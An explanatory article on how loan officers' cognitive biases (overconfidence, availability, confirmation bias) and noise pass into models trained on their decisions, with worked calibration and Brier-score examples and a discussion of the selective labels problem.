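# Debiasing human judgement with AI support: finding and correcting human bias in automated decisions

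## What biased judgement is and how automated systems come to depend on it

Debiasing is any procedure meant to reduce systematic error in people's judgements, or in data derived from those judgements. It began as a problem in psychology but now concerns software too, because many organisations build automated decision systems from their staff's past decisions. An automated decision system is software that decides a case, or that produces a score or recommendation for a person to use in deciding it. If the staff erred in a consistent direction, the software can reproduce that error along with their expertise.

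A mortgage lender might want to automate the work of its loan officers, who are slow and expensive and disagree with one another. Most of what they look at (credit score, income, debts, the value of the house) is already a number. The lender therefore plans to train a scoring system on years of old applications, each marked with an officer's decision, so that it decides new applications as the officers would. Tenev (2024), in *De-Biasing Models of Biased Decisions*, studied this arrangement using 2,067,993 real US mortgage applications from 2018. Tenev, an economist at the federal agency that supervises national banks, points out that a regulator might also want such a model as a baseline for identifying unusual decisions.

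A system that copies the officers can learn from every application on file, because each one has a decision, whereas the lender only learns whether a loan is repaid if somebody granted it. But copying the officers makes their opinion the standard of correctness. If they were too hard on some kind of applicant, a system that copies them faithfully will be too hard on the same applicants. It will still score as fully accurate on the usual test, which compares its output with the officers' decisions.

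### Four senses of "bias"

The people who meet to plan such a project will probably all say "bias" and mean different things by it.

Psychologists use "bias" to mean cognitive bias, a systematic error in judgement that comes from how people search for, recall or weigh information. Daniel Kahneman, who did as much as anyone to establish the idea, told Nesterak in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’* that bias is both an average error and the psychological mechanism behind it. *Human cognitive biases present in Artificial Intelligence*, a review by psychologists, treats biases and heuristics (mental shortcuts) as two sides of one phenomenon, because the shortcuts work most of the time but people keep using them when conditions have changed. The three biases that matter most at the lender are overconfidence (being surer than results justify), availability (judging how likely something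 is by how easily examples come to mind) and confirmation bias (favouring evidence for what one already believes).

The lender's compliance department uses "bias" to mean social bias, which is less favourable treatment of people because of the group they belong to. *Automating Data Annotation under Strategic Human Agents* (2024) cites an experiment in which Brock and De Haas found that more than 300 Turkish loan officers were biased against women whose profiles were identical to men's. By contrast, Hu, Huang and colleagues found in *Uncovering the Source of Machine Bias* (2022) that human evaluators favoured women on an Asian platform for small loans, which averaged about $450.

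In statistics, an estimate is biased if it is too high or too low on average, whether or not anyone behaved badly. A lender that calculates its default rate from the loans it granted will probably underestimate the risk across all applicants, because its loan officers had already rejected many of the riskiest ones.

Algorithmic bias is the least settled of the four terms. *Algorithmic bias* (Fazelpour and Danks, 2021) defines it neutrally, as systematic deviation in an algorithm's output, performance or impact from some statistical, moral, social or other norm. Under this definition, the same code can be biased at one institution and unbiased at another. *Minimizing Bias in Computer Systems* (Friedman, Brok and colleagues, 1996) uses a stricter definition, in which a system is biased only if it discriminates both systematically and unfairly. A model that overstates every applicant's risk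 by two percentage points is biased under the neutral definition, but not under the strict one if no applicant is treated unfairly relative to another. The neutral definition suits the lender better because the lender wants to find both unfair errors and errors that affect everyone alike, but it requires the lender to say each time which standard the output departs from.

One kind of bias can lead to another. Say a loan officer remembers a spectacular default in one district and starts to overrate the risk of every application from there, which is a cognitive bias. Most of the district's residents are Latino, so the officer denies Latino applicants more often than their finances warrant. The lender's records are then a statistically biased record of who is creditworthy, and a model trained on them produces biased scores.

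That chain is an illustration, but there is evidence for some of its links. Hu and colleagues fitted a mathematical model of the evaluators' decisions to 311,200 applications and separated two biases that look alike from outside. One was a preference for women that did not change with a borrower's repayment record. The other was a belief that men were worse credit risks, which faded as evaluators watched a particular borrower repay. The belief had some basis, since women on the platform did default less, but removing either bias in simulation raised the platform's expected profit. When judging a returning borrower, the evaluators put about 98% of the weight on how often the borrower had shown a "positive attitude" to the debt, and almost none on what they had believed before. These estimates depend on how accurately the model describes the evaluators' thinking, though the researchers did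 check it with a survey of the evaluators.

Tenev tested the last link, from records to scores. He took real loan decisions and randomly changed approvals to denials for Hispanic and Latino applicants, until their denial rate in the training data rose from 9.5% to 19.3%. A model trained on the altered decisions denied 17.3% of Hispanic and Latino applicants, even though it wasn't given anyone's ethnicity. This shows that a model can absorb bias of the kind Tenev added, but not how much bias the original decisions contained. In those decisions, the denial rate for everyone else was 6.2%, and differences in income, savings or credit history might explain some or all of the gap. Those differences may have unjust causes of their own, even if the loan officers added no bias. Models also don't always inherit bias from their data. Tenev calls this an empirical question that depends on the data and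 the model, and Hu and colleagues report that algorithms trained on their platform's data reduced both of the evaluators' biases.

### Bias and noise

Officers also disagree with each other for no good reason. This is noise, which is unwanted scatter in judgements of the same case, with no consistent direction. In *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein illustrate the difference between bias and noise with teams at a shooting range. A biased team's shots land together but off the target, so it is easy to predict where the next one will land, while a noisy team's shots land all over.

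When several people judge one case and the right answer is known, the two kinds of error add up exactly:

mean squared error = bias² + variance of the judgements

Bias here is the average judgement minus the right answer, and variance is the average squared difference between each judgement and the average judgement. The formula holds because each person's error is the difference between their judgement and the average judgement, plus the difference between the average judgement and the right answer. When this sum is squared and averaged over the group, the cross term drops out because differences from an average always sum to zero, leaving the variance plus the squared bias.

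Suppose long experience shows that 10% of loans of a certain type go bad. Five officers assess an application for one and put the risk at 12, 14, 16, 18 and 20%. Their average is 16%, so the bias is 6 points and its square is 36. The variance of their estimates is 8. Their errors are 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 points, so the mean squared error is 44, which is the squared bias plus the variance.

If the lender replaces the five opinions with their average, the 8 disappears and the 36 stays. Averaging reduces noise because one officer's excess offsets another's shortfall, but it does not reduce an error that every officer shares. Adding more officers therefore makes the average steadier without reducing the bias. With 25 independent judgements, each with a variance of 8, the variance of the average falls to 0.32, but the bias is still 6 points. The judgements need to be independent because officers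 who discuss a case before writing down a figure tend to share errors, which averaging does not cancel.

Training a model involves much the same averaging. Given thousands of similar applications, the model settles near the officers' average decision. This removes much of the officers' noise, which is a real gain, but keeps the bias they shared. Whether one officer's bias also remains depends on how applications are assigned. The platform in Hu and colleagues' study assigned them to evaluators at random, so one evaluator's severity would mostly average out. If a single officer handles every application from one county, the model reproduces that officer's severity for the county.

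Organisations tend to underestimate noise. Nesterak cites an example from *Noise*, by Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, in which executives expected insurance underwriters to differ by about 10% when judging the same case, but they differed by about 55%. An organisation can measure noise without knowing the right answer, by having several people judge the same case separately. Bias is harder to measure because the first term of the formula includes the true value.

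### How a model learns from past decisions

The lender's system uses supervised learning. A program receives past cases with the answers attached, adjusts itself until its outputs come close to those answers, and then produces outputs for cases without answers. People make choices at every stage of this process. Tenev used XGBoost, a common program of this kind that combines many small decision trees.

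| Part | At the lender | What somebody has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | Old applications | Which years, branches and types of loan to include |
| Features (the facts the model may use) | Credit score, debt relative to income, loan relative to property value, county | What to record, and what to leave out |
| Target (the quantity to predict) | Approval by an officer | Whether approval, repayment or profit is the thing worth predicting |
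| Labels (the answer attached to each case) | "Approved" or "denied" | The application itself, which an officer judged at the time |
| Threshold (the cutoff score) | The score below which the lender says no | How many good applicants to lose in order to avoid one bad loan |

The officers' judgement is easiest to see in the labels, where systematic error is called label bias. The choice of target probably deserves more attention than it gets. Fazelpour and Danks discuss universities that want to predict "student success", which could mean grades, salary or the respect of fellow students. Even the choice between first-year and second-year grades can change the results for minority students, if those students face extra difficulties in their first year. The lender has a similar choice. It could predict repayment instead of approval, and the labels would then come from payment records rather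 than officers' opinions. But the officers would still have decided who got a loan, and only those applicants would have payment records. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

Most models of this kind produce a continuous score, and the lender must choose a cutoff to turn it into yes or no. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* explains that a score of 0.7 is accurate if seven in ten of the people who receive it do what the model predicted, even though the prediction was wrong for the other three. A single case therefore cannot show that a score was mistaken. Tenev set the cutoff so that the model would deny 7.2% of applicants, the same share as in the altered training data, compared with 6.5% in the original data. A lender that sets its cutoff this way, which is a natural thing to do, applies its officers' overall severity to new applicants even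 if it has corrected every individual score.

Most of these choices are made before any training. *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022), published by the US standards institute NIST, places the framing of the problem and the search for data in a "pre-design" stage. It warns that decisions made at this stage can reflect the limited viewpoint of whoever has the power to make them.

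The lender must also decide how to use the score. It can let the system approve and deny applications by itself, show the score to an officer who decides, or have the system handle the clear cases and officers the doubtful ones. Under full automation, the officers' biases reach applicants only through the model. When the system advises, those biases can enter twice, once through the training data and again when an officer decides whether to accept the score. Officers may also follow a bad score despite better evidence, which is known as automation bias, so giving them the final decision doesn't guarantee that they will catch the model's mistakes.

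### The research behind it, and the order of work

Three research traditions bear on this problem. From the 1950s, psychologists compared clinicians' predictions with those of simple statistical formulas. The formulas usually did as well or better, by about 10% in one comparison that Hu and colleagues cite, though experts kept an advantage in some settings, such as rare events that no formula had covered. Research on heuristics and biases, which von Felten (2025), in *Beyond Isolation*, traces to Kahneman and Amos Tversky in the early 1970s, described how human judgement goes wrong. Both traditions gave people reasons to hand decisions to a formula. Work on bias in computer systems, which became a field in the 1990s, gave reasons for caution. Friedman and colleagues distinguished bias that exists in society before the system does, bias that arises from technical design, and bias that emerges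 in use, when the users or their circumstances change. Banking was an early concern. Joseph Weizenbaum, who had developed one of the first computer systems for the Bank of America, argued that computers let large institutions entrench their existing structures, as Abeba Birhane recounts in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. The traditions conflict less than they seem to, because a formula can correct an expert when it is fitted to what later happened, but has no independent source of correction when it is fitted to the expert's own verdicts.

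Much of the lender's work comes before anyone trains a model. The lender first measures how overconfident its loan officers are and how much availability and confirmation bias affect their decisions. It then has to test its past decisions, although nobody knows whether the denied applicants would have repaid a loan. With those measurements, it can trace where errors enter the data, the labels and the model. It can then train its officers before collecting more of their judgements, and adjust the judgements and labels it already has. The lender can choose fairly between the officers and the algorithm only after making these corrections, because an earlier comparison would score the algorithm against the officers' uncorrected opinions. If officers still make the decisions, an AI assistant may improve their judgement. When officers and a model work together, the lender has to keep checking both,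 because decisions officers make with the model's advice may become labels for the next model.

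## Recognising and measuring overconfidence, availability and confirmation bias

The outcome of a single loan can't show that an officer's forecast was wrong, and the same is true of a model's score. To find out whether its officers are overconfident, a lender has to collect many loans that they gave the same chance of repayment, such as 70%, and count how many were repaid.

Availability and confirmation bias also take many cases to detect, but they need different records. The lender can detect availability bias by comparing officers' estimates of how often something happens with the true count. To detect confirmation bias, it has to know which evidence an officer looked for and when. Ordinary loan files probably hold little of this information. They show that an officer approved an application in March, but not how sure the officer was or which document they opened first. The lender therefore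 has to start recording more before it can do some of the measuring.

### Overconfidence

*The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) separates three errors that psychologists had long called "overconfidence". Overestimation is overrating one's own performance, as when a loan officer believes that 95 of her last 100 approvals will repay and only 80 do. Overplacement is overrating oneself relative to others. If the officer thinks she gets ten more cases per hundred right than her colleagues, but she really gets four more, she has overplaced herself by six. Overprecision is being too certain that one's beliefs are accurate. The officer shows it if she is 90% sure that each repossessed house will sell within a certain range, but half of them sell outside it.

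The same person can make these errors in opposite directions. Moore and Healy gave 82 people 18 ten-question trivia quizzes, each easy, medium or hard. Before and after each quiz, participants estimated the probability of each possible score, both for themselves and for a randomly chosen earlier participant. The payment rule was designed so that participants earned the most by reporting these probabilities honestly.

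| Quiz | Average score | Average score people thought they had | Overestimation | Overplacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8.86 | 8.64 | −0.22 | +0.48 |
| Medium | 5.92 | 5.93 | +0.01 | +0.04 |
| Hard | 0.71 | 1.50 | +0.79 | −1.36 |

On hard quizzes, people overestimated their scores but thought they had done worse than others. On easy quizzes they did the reverse. Moore and Healy can explain both patterns by imperfect information, without assuming vanity. Suppose a woman expects to score 5 on a quiz that turns out to be very hard, and everyone, including her, scores 1. She feels that it went badly but can't fully trust the feeling, so she guesses that she scored 2. She knows even less about how the others did, so her guess for them stays closer to her original expectation, say 3. She has overestimated her own score by a point and wrongly concluded that she did worse than everyone else.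 Practice did not help participants estimate their scores more accurately in later rounds.

Unlike the other two errors, overprecision appeared at every level of difficulty. Moore and Healy took the range of scores that each person was about 90% sure of and found that the real score fell inside it 73.1% of the time. The figure was 55.1% before people had seen the quiz and 85.6% after they had taken it, so better information reduced overprecision but did not eliminate it. The theory that explains the other two errors does not explain this one. Soll, Palley and colleagues offer a partial explanation in *Overconfidence in probability distributions*. They suggest that people know there are things they don't know, but don't know how to allow for this when they assign probabilities, and so give too much probability to the answer they favour.

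Expertise helps less than one would expect. McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv (2008), in *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, asked 43 information technology professionals and 92 students at the University of California, San Diego, for ranges that they were 90% sure contained the right answer. Half of the 40 questions were about the IT industry and half about the university, so each group were experts on one half and novices on the other. Only 41% of the ranges contained the answer on questions about percentages, and 39% on questions about quantities. Experts did about as badly as novices on percentages (44% against 41%) and slightly better on quantities (43% against 36%). For percentages, the experts' ranges were centred closer to the truth but were also narrower, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Another group of students, asked to predict the results for percentages, expected the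 experts' ranges to contain the answer about 75% of the time.

Experts' estimates can be useful even when their ranges miss the true value. If a house sells for $525,000, an estimate of $480,000 to $520,000 misses the price and an estimate of $200,000 to $800,000 contains it, but the first is more useful for deciding how much to lend against the house. The lender should therefore check how wide its officers' ranges are and how far the midpoints fall from the true value, as well as how often the ranges contain it.

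Professional forecasters are overconfident too. The Irish Times' *Professional forecasters can't forecast* (2024) reports on an analysis of 16,559 economic forecasts made since 1968, in which the forecasters were 53% confident on average and right 23% of the time. When they were 100% confident, they were right about two-thirds of the time. Weather forecasters are the usual counterexample. A 1981 review, which Daily Speculations reposted as *Calibration of Probabilities* (2023), concluded that they are "quite well calibrated" and noted that they typically have years of practice in giving probabilities. They also learn the next day whether it rained. The economists received regular feedback too, so feedback alone can't explain the difference, but the delay may matter. Liberty Street Economics, the New York Fed's research blog, found that professional forecasters judged their own uncertainty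 reasonably well over short horizons and badly beyond one year. Loan officers often wait years to learn how a loan turned out, so their situation is closer to that of economists making long-range forecasts.

The best-known objection to these findings came from Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues, who argued in 1991 that researchers had created much of the overconfidence by their choice of questions. People rely on rules of thumb that usually work, such as guessing that the more famous of two cities is the larger. If a researcher picks questions because the answers are surprising, the rule will fail unusually often, and people who were right to trust it will look overconfident. Moore and Healy acknowledge that overconfidence falls when researchers draw questions at random from a familiar subject, and that it is smaller when people estimate how many answers they got right than when they rate their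 confidence in each answer. They reply that random samples contain more easy questions, on which people tend to underestimate themselves, and that rating each answer separately mixes up overestimation with overprecision. They also report that changing the form of the question makes overprecision larger or smaller but does not reverse it.

A lender can avoid the selection problem by using every loan from a given period, or a random sample of them. It should not use the loans that staff remember, since those are likely to be the ones that went wrong.

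### Scoring the officers' forecasts

A calibration curve is the standard way to show overconfidence. To draw one, a lender groups its loan officers' repayment forecasts by stated probability, then plots that probability on the horizontal axis and the share of borrowers who repaid on the vertical axis. Perfectly calibrated forecasts fall on the diagonal. If officers are too sure that borrowers will repay, the points on the right fall below it.

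Jeffrey Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, drew such a curve for military and civilian security officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. He asked 1,894 of them to judge the chances that various statements were true, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Statements they gave a 90% chance were true 57% of the time, and statements they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. Some officials used words instead of numbers, and the statements they called "almost certain" were true 68% of the time. A lender whose old files contain phrases like "strong application" but no probabilities can similarly calculate how often the applicants described by each phrase repaid.

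Friedman measured quick survey answers, which may differ from careful judgements. He cites a study of 1,514 forecasts that Canadian intelligence analysts made as part of their job, which found that the analysts were underconfident. So the lender shouldn't assume its officers are overconfident without checking.

Suppose it looks at 1,000 loans that it granted, for which officers wrote down the chance of repayment at the time.

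| Officers' forecast | Loans | Repaid | Share repaid | Forecast too high by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 200 | 120 | 60% | 0 points |
| 80% | 300 | 210 | 70% | 10 points |
| 95% | 500 | 400 | 80% | 15 points |
| All loans (average 83.5%) | 1,000 | 730 | 73% | 10.5 points |

Borrowers the officers rated higher repaid more often, but the officers were overconfident, especially about the loans they rated highest.

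The Brier score turns this into a single number:

Brier score = average of (forecast − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the borrower repaid and 0 if not, and lower scores are better. An officer who gives a 95% chance of repayment scores 0.0025 if the borrower repays and 0.9025 if the borrower defaults, so a confident mistake is penalised heavily. An officer who answered 50% every time would score 0.25. The officers score 0.20525 across the 1,000 loans.

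By itself that number doesn't show what the officers are doing wrong. In 1973 Allan Murphy showed how to split it:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability measures how far the forecasts were from the repayment rates in each group. Despite the name, a low value is good, and Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, suggest that "miscalibration" would be a better label. The lender squares the gap in each row, weights it by the number of loans and averages:

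(200 × 0² + 300 × 0.10² + 500 × 0.15²) / 1,000 = 0.01425

Resolution measures how well the officers separated good loans from bad ones, so here a high value is good. The calculation is the same, except that it uses the gap between each group's repayment rate and the overall rate of 73%:

(200 × 0.13² + 300 × 0.03² + 500 × 0.07²) / 1,000 = 0.0061

Uncertainty measures how hard the loans were to predict in the first place. It depends only on the overall repayment rate, and the officers have no influence over it once they have granted the loans:

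0.73 × 0.27 = 0.1971

Putting the terms together gives 0.01425 − 0.0061 + 0.1971 = 0.20525, which matches the score calculated directly.

Forecasting the 73% base rate for every loan, without knowing anything about individual applicants, would have scored 0.1971, which is better than the officers' score. Nobody knew the 73% in advance, so last year's repayment rate would be a fairer comparison. That rate would not need to match 73% closely, because any single figure between 64% and 82%, applied to every loan, would have beaten the officers.

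The officers' resolution is above zero, so their forecasts still contain information that the base rate lacks, but they lose more through miscalibration than they gain by telling applicants apart. Friedman found the same pattern among security officials. Their average Brier score was 0.280, worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% to everything, although they could clearly tell likelier statements from less likely ones. He calculates that 96% of them would have scored better if they had been less certain in every answer. If the lender replaced its officers' 80% with 70% and their 95% with 80%, their score on these loans would fall to 0.191, better than the base-rate forecast. This adjustment is called recalibration, and the rule has to be tested on new loans.

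How much miscalibration matters depends on how the lender uses the forecasts. If it only wants to pick the best 500 applicants out of 1,000, the forecasts only need to rank applicants correctly. If it sets interest rates by risk, or approves everyone above a 90% chance of repaying, it will lose money when an officer gives applicants a 95% chance and only 80% of them repay.

#### Reading the result carefully

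The lender should check whether it has found overprecision or just optimism. The officers' forecasts averaged 83.5% and 73% of borrowers repaid, so the officers were too hopeful about loans in general. The square of that overall gap, 0.011, makes up more than three-quarters of the reliability term. The rest is there because the gap grew as the officers became more confident. A table of granted loans can't fully separate the two explanations, because all the forecasts are above 50%, where optimism and overprecision both make forecasts too high. The lender could also ask officers for 90% ranges for the sale prices of repossessed houses. If prices often fall outside the ranges on both sides, the officers are overprecise. If nearly all the prices outside the ranges are below them, the officers are mainly optimistic.

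Noise can also look like overconfidence. Some applications get a 95% because the officer was in a good mood and would have said 85% on another day. Those applicants repay less than 95% of the time, so repayment rates fall below the forecasts at the top of the curve even if the officer's errors have no consistent direction. But errors that cancel out would leave the average forecast about right, and here it is 10.5 points too high.

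Small samples can make a well-calibrated officer look overconfident. An officer who rated 20 applicants at 80% and saw 14 of them repay has the same ten-point gap as the second row of the table, but a perfectly calibrated officer would do at least that badly about one time in five. Chance is very unlikely to produce that gap across 300 loans, unless a recession or a local factory closure made many of the borrowers default together. Chance also inflates the reliability term, because repayment rates in even a perfectly calibrated officer's groups rarely match the forecasts exactly. For forecasts like these, it would add less than 0.0005 with 1,000 loans but about 0.009 with 50. *A bias-corrected decomposition of the Brier score* (Ferro and Fricker, 2012) offers a correction for this.

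The choice of loans affects the other terms. If the lender pools mortgages with credit cards, officers get credit for resolution just by knowing that the two products have different default rates, so the lender should score each product separately. If officers use every number from 1 to 99, the lender has to group similar forecasts before doing the split, and the results will depend somewhat on the grouping. The table also leaves out everyone the officers turned down, and handling those missing outcomes requires separate methods.

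To measure overestimation and overplacement, the lender has to ask officers to judge their own performance. After a batch of 50 approvals, each officer can write down how many loans they expect to be repaid and how that number will compare with a colleague's. The files in each batch should be of similar difficulty. If Moore and Healy's results carry over, officers will tend to underestimate their own results on routine files and overestimate them on hard ones, and pooling the two could hide both errors.

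### Availability

Tversky and Kahneman (1973) pointed out in *Availability* that ease of recall is usually a good guide to how common something is, because people more easily recall what they have met more often. Ease of recall misleads when something other than frequency makes examples easy to remember.

In their best-known experiment on availability, Tversky and Kahneman asked 152 people whether each of five consonants (K, L, N, R and V) appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place. But it is much easier to think of words that begin with K than words with K in third place, and 105 of the 152 people chose first place for most of the letters. The median estimate was that each letter appeared twice as often in first place as in third. In a version where each person judged a single letter, paying people for accuracy made no difference.

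In another experiment, people listened to a recording of 39 names, 19 of famous people of one sex and 20 of less famous people of the other. When asked which sex had more names, 80 of 99 people wrongly chose the one with the famous names. Other people, who were asked to write down every name they could remember, recalled on average about 12 of the famous names and about 8 of the others.

The same error turns up in judgements about real risks. *Availability*, an essay on the website Read the Sequences, describes a 1978 study in which Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues asked people to compare causes of death. People thought accidents killed about as many people as disease, when disease killed about sixteen times as many. They also thought homicide was more common than suicide, when suicide was twice as common. An obvious explanation is that people hear more about murders. A loan officer may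 hear about defaults in a similar way, since colleagues talk about the borrower who stripped the copper pipes out of a house and vanished, but not about the hundreds who pay on time.

People who judge by availability might count the examples they recall, or they might go by how easily the examples come to mind. Either would lead to the same wrong answer in the fame experiment. Norbert Schwarz and colleagues separated the two in *Ease of Retrieval as Information* (1991). Some participants described six occasions on which they had been assertive and others described twelve, and then everyone rated their own assertiveness. Those who described twelve had more evidence of being assertive, but they had found it hard to think of so many, and they rated themselves as less assertive than those who described six. The difficulty evidently affected their ratings more than the examples did. Telling an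 officer to "think of more cases" as a remedy can therefore push their judgement the wrong way if they struggle to find them.

Gigerenzer's objection about the choice of questions applies to the letter experiment. Tversky and Kahneman reported that only eight consonants appear more often in third place than in first, and they chose their five from those eight. Someone who assumed that consonants usually come first would therefore get every question wrong, even though the assumption holds for most consonants. In *Are Judgments of the Positional Frequencies of Letters Systematically Biased Due to Availability?* (1998), Sedlmeier, Hertwig and Gigerenzer tested a wider range of letters in German. They found that people's estimates followed the real frequencies, though people overestimated low frequencies and underestimated high ones. Availability did not explain this pattern. The letter result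 is therefore weaker evidence than its reputation suggests. The fame experiment doesn't have this problem, because the researchers made the lists themselves and reversed the roles of men and women in half of them.

To test for availability, the lender can ask officers to estimate default rates for various districts, occupations and loan types, and compare the answers with its records. It then needs to check whether officers overestimate more where there has been a memorable default. A gap between estimates and records isn't enough to show availability, because people who are unsure tend to guess too high for rare events and too low for common ones, as the German participants did. Suppose two districts both have a default rate of 8%, but one had a notorious default last year. If officers estimate 15% for that district and 9% for the other, availability is a good explanation for the difference.

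The lender can also check for availability bias by using past decisions to see whether an officer's denials jump after a vivid event. Suppose an officer denied 10% of applications from a district before one of her loans there defaulted spectacularly, and 16% in the two months afterwards. Over the same period, colleagues who had no part in that loan went from 10% to 11% on similar applications. Subtracting their one-point rise, which accounts for changes in the district itself, leaves five points that probably come from the officer's experience. The default gave her very little new information about risk. If 80 of the last 1,000 loans in the district had defaulted, one more raises the rate from 8.0% to about 8.1%. A jump that fades after a few months, with no change in the district's repayment record, would also point to availability bias. If everyone in the office has heard about the default,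 the lender will have to compare her with officers at another branch.

Availability can also make people see connections that aren't there. Tversky and Kahneman describe experiments by Loren and Jean Chapman, who gave untrained people drawings by supposed psychiatric patients, along with the patients' diagnoses. The participants reported that suspicious patients tended to draw peculiar eyes, because most people associate suspicion with eyes. They kept seeing such connections even when the material contained the opposite pattern. Loan officers could believe for years that restaurant owners don't repay in the same way, particularly if they mostly look for evidence that it is true.

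### Confirmation bias

Confirmation bias can affect which evidence people look for, how they interpret it and what they remember of it. In his 1998 review *Confirmation Bias*, Raymond Nickerson distinguished the bias from deliberately building a case, as a lawyer does for a client. People who show the bias generally believe they are being fair.

The classic experiment on seeking evidence is Peter Wason's 2-4-6 task, from 1960. Wason told participants that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a rule, and asked them to discover it by proposing other sets of three numbers. He told them whether each set fitted the rule. Most people formed a guess such as "even numbers going up by two" and tried sets that fitted it, such as 8, 10, 12. These sets also fitted Wason's rule, so participants became surer of their guess. But the rule was "increasing numbers", and trying 1, 2, 3 would have shown them that their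 guess was too narrow. Only 6 of the 29 participants announced the correct rule without first announcing a wrong one.

In *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* (1979), Lord, Ross and Lepper studied how people read evidence. They recruited 48 students, half of whom supported capital punishment and half of whom opposed it. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that executions deter murder and the other that they don't. The researchers swapped the studies' methods between students, so that each method was paired with the deterrence finding for some and the opposite finding for others. Students on both sides thought the study they agreed with was better done, and afterwards they said their views had become stronger.

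The first part of that result has held up better than the second. Lord, Ross and Lepper relied on students' own reports of how their views had changed. In *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (2020), Guess and Coppock ran three large survey experiments, including one on capital punishment, and found that people generally moved towards the evidence they were shown, even when it went against their views. It can also be reasonable to examine a surprising study more critically. If an officer has seen 2,000 loans and a report contradicts that experience, she has some reason to check the report's methods before accepting it. She makes a mistake if she would have accepted the same methods in a report that agreed with her.

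Researchers disagree most about the 2-4-6 task. Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha argued in 1987 that looking for cases that fit a guess, which they called positive testing, is often an efficient way to learn. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, summarise the argument as saying that positive testing is close to the best possible strategy when the thing one is looking for is rare.

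Suppose 100 of a lender's 10,000 applications are fraudulent, and an officer suspects the 100 applications with payslips from one employer. If she checks 50 of those, she will soon know whether her suspicion is justified. If she checks 50 of the other 9,900 instead, she will probably find nothing, even if they include half of the fraud, because only about one in 200 of them would be fraudulent.

Positive testing misleads people when their guess is narrower than the truth, as it was for Wason's participants. Suppose a broker is committing the fraud by forging payslips from a dozen employers. The officer keeps finding forgeries from the one employer she suspects, and each makes her surer that this employer is the problem. She never opens the files that would lead her to the broker. Her findings are accurate, but they would have been the same whether the employer or the broker was responsible.

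Batista and Griffiths ran a new version of the task with 557 people, in which the rule was "all three numbers must be even". Participants stated a guess, and an AI agent, rather than the participant, then chose another set that fitted the rule. When the agent chose sets to fit each person's guess, 8.4% of people found the rule. When it chose sets that contradicted the guess, 14.1% did, a difference small enough to be chance. When it showed random sets regardless of the guess, 29.5% did. More people dropped out of the random version, which may have inflated that figure, but the gap is large. Random sets may have worked best because they could contradict several wrong assumptions at once, including ones the person had not mentioned. This suggests a simple precaution for lenders: having officers review some old files picked at random as well as the ones they think are worth checking.

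The wording of a question can also favour one answer. Friedman asked half of his officials questions such as how likely it was that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and asked the other half the same questions reversed. The average answers to each pair should add up to 100%. Across 280 pairs they added up to 110% on average, and 244 pairs exceeded 100%. Friedman suggests that people find it easier to imagine how a statement could be true than how it could be false, which would make this partly an effect of availability, or that they tend to agree with what is put to them. A lender can run the same test by asking some officers how likely an applicant is to repay and others how likely the same applicant is to default. If the two averages add up to well over 100%, the wording of the lender's forms is affecting its decisions.

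To catch confirmation bias in casework, the lender needs a log of which documents each officer opened or requested, and when. Each officer should also record a provisional view after reading the first page, so that the lender can tell whether a search followed from a belief or led to it. The lender can then compare officers who leaned towards approval with officers who leaned towards denial on the same application. If the first group mostly asks for proof of savings and the second mostly asks about old missed payments, each group is looking for support for its initial view. Search terms can also reveal confirmation bias. Batista and Griffiths cite research by Leung and Urminsky in which people looked up "caffeine health risks" or "caffeine health benefits", depending on what they already believed, instead of "caffeine health effects", and did not notice that this skewed what they found.

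A one-sided log isn't proof of bias. An officer who sees that an applicant's income is far below the minimum has no reason to look for evidence in the applicant's favour, because nothing she found would change the decision. The lender should therefore concentrate on borderline applications, and on documents that could have tipped the decision either way. The lender also can't tell from a log how an officer interpreted what she read. To test this, it can give two randomly chosen groups of officers the same borderline file, with the encouraging documents first for one group and the discouraging ones first for the other. Both groups see the same evidence, so if the first group approves the loan noticeably more often, its early impression has shaped how it read the rest.

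## Testing past decisions when the right answer is missing

A lender checking its officers' past decisions has outcomes only for the applicants they approved, which is known as the selective labels problem. Hospitals have the same problem with tests for heart attack, because only the patients a doctor chose to test have a result. *The Selective Labels Problem* uses the example of bail to explain that the cases with known outcomes aren't a random sample, because the people whose judgement is being checked selected them.

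The problem completely hides one type of mistake, which is denying a loan to someone who would have repaid it. The lender's records show only the opposite mistake, when an officer approves a loan and the borrower defaults. An officer who turns down everyone she has the slightest doubt about will therefore have an excellent repayment record, and the lender won't know which good customers she turned away.

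### Why a simple comparison fails

Suppose 200 applicants have the same income, debts and credit score. Officers interview all of them and approve the 100 who seem to have steady work, of whom 90 repay. They deny the other 100, of whom only 50 would have repaid. A model trained on the granted loans has no data from the interviews. It predicts that applicants with this kind of file will repay 90% of the time, and this looks accurate in testing because the lender can only test it on loans that officers granted. If the lender then replaces the officers with the model, it approves all 200 applicants and 140 of them, or 70%, repay.

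The records would look the same if the interviews were worthless and 90 of the 100 denied applicants would have repaid too. In that case, the model would be right and the officers would have needlessly turned away 90 good customers. The lender cannot determine which case is true by analyzing these 200 files.

A common fix is to give each denied applicant the average outcome of approved applicants with similar files. This assumes that outcomes are what statisticians call "missing at random", which means that among people with the same recorded facts, the officer's decision is unrelated to repayment. That assumption holds in the second story but not in the first. The fix also fails if officers denied everyone of a certain kind, such as every applicant with a recent bankruptcy, because there are then no similar approved applicants to average.

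A lender can work out how much the missing outcomes could matter without assuming anything about them. Suppose it approved 700 of 1,000 applicants and 560 repaid. If none of the 300 denied applicants would have repaid, the repayment rate among all applicants would be 56%. If all of them would have, it would be 86%. The range is as wide as the share of applicants denied, so collecting more records of the same kind doesn't narrow it.

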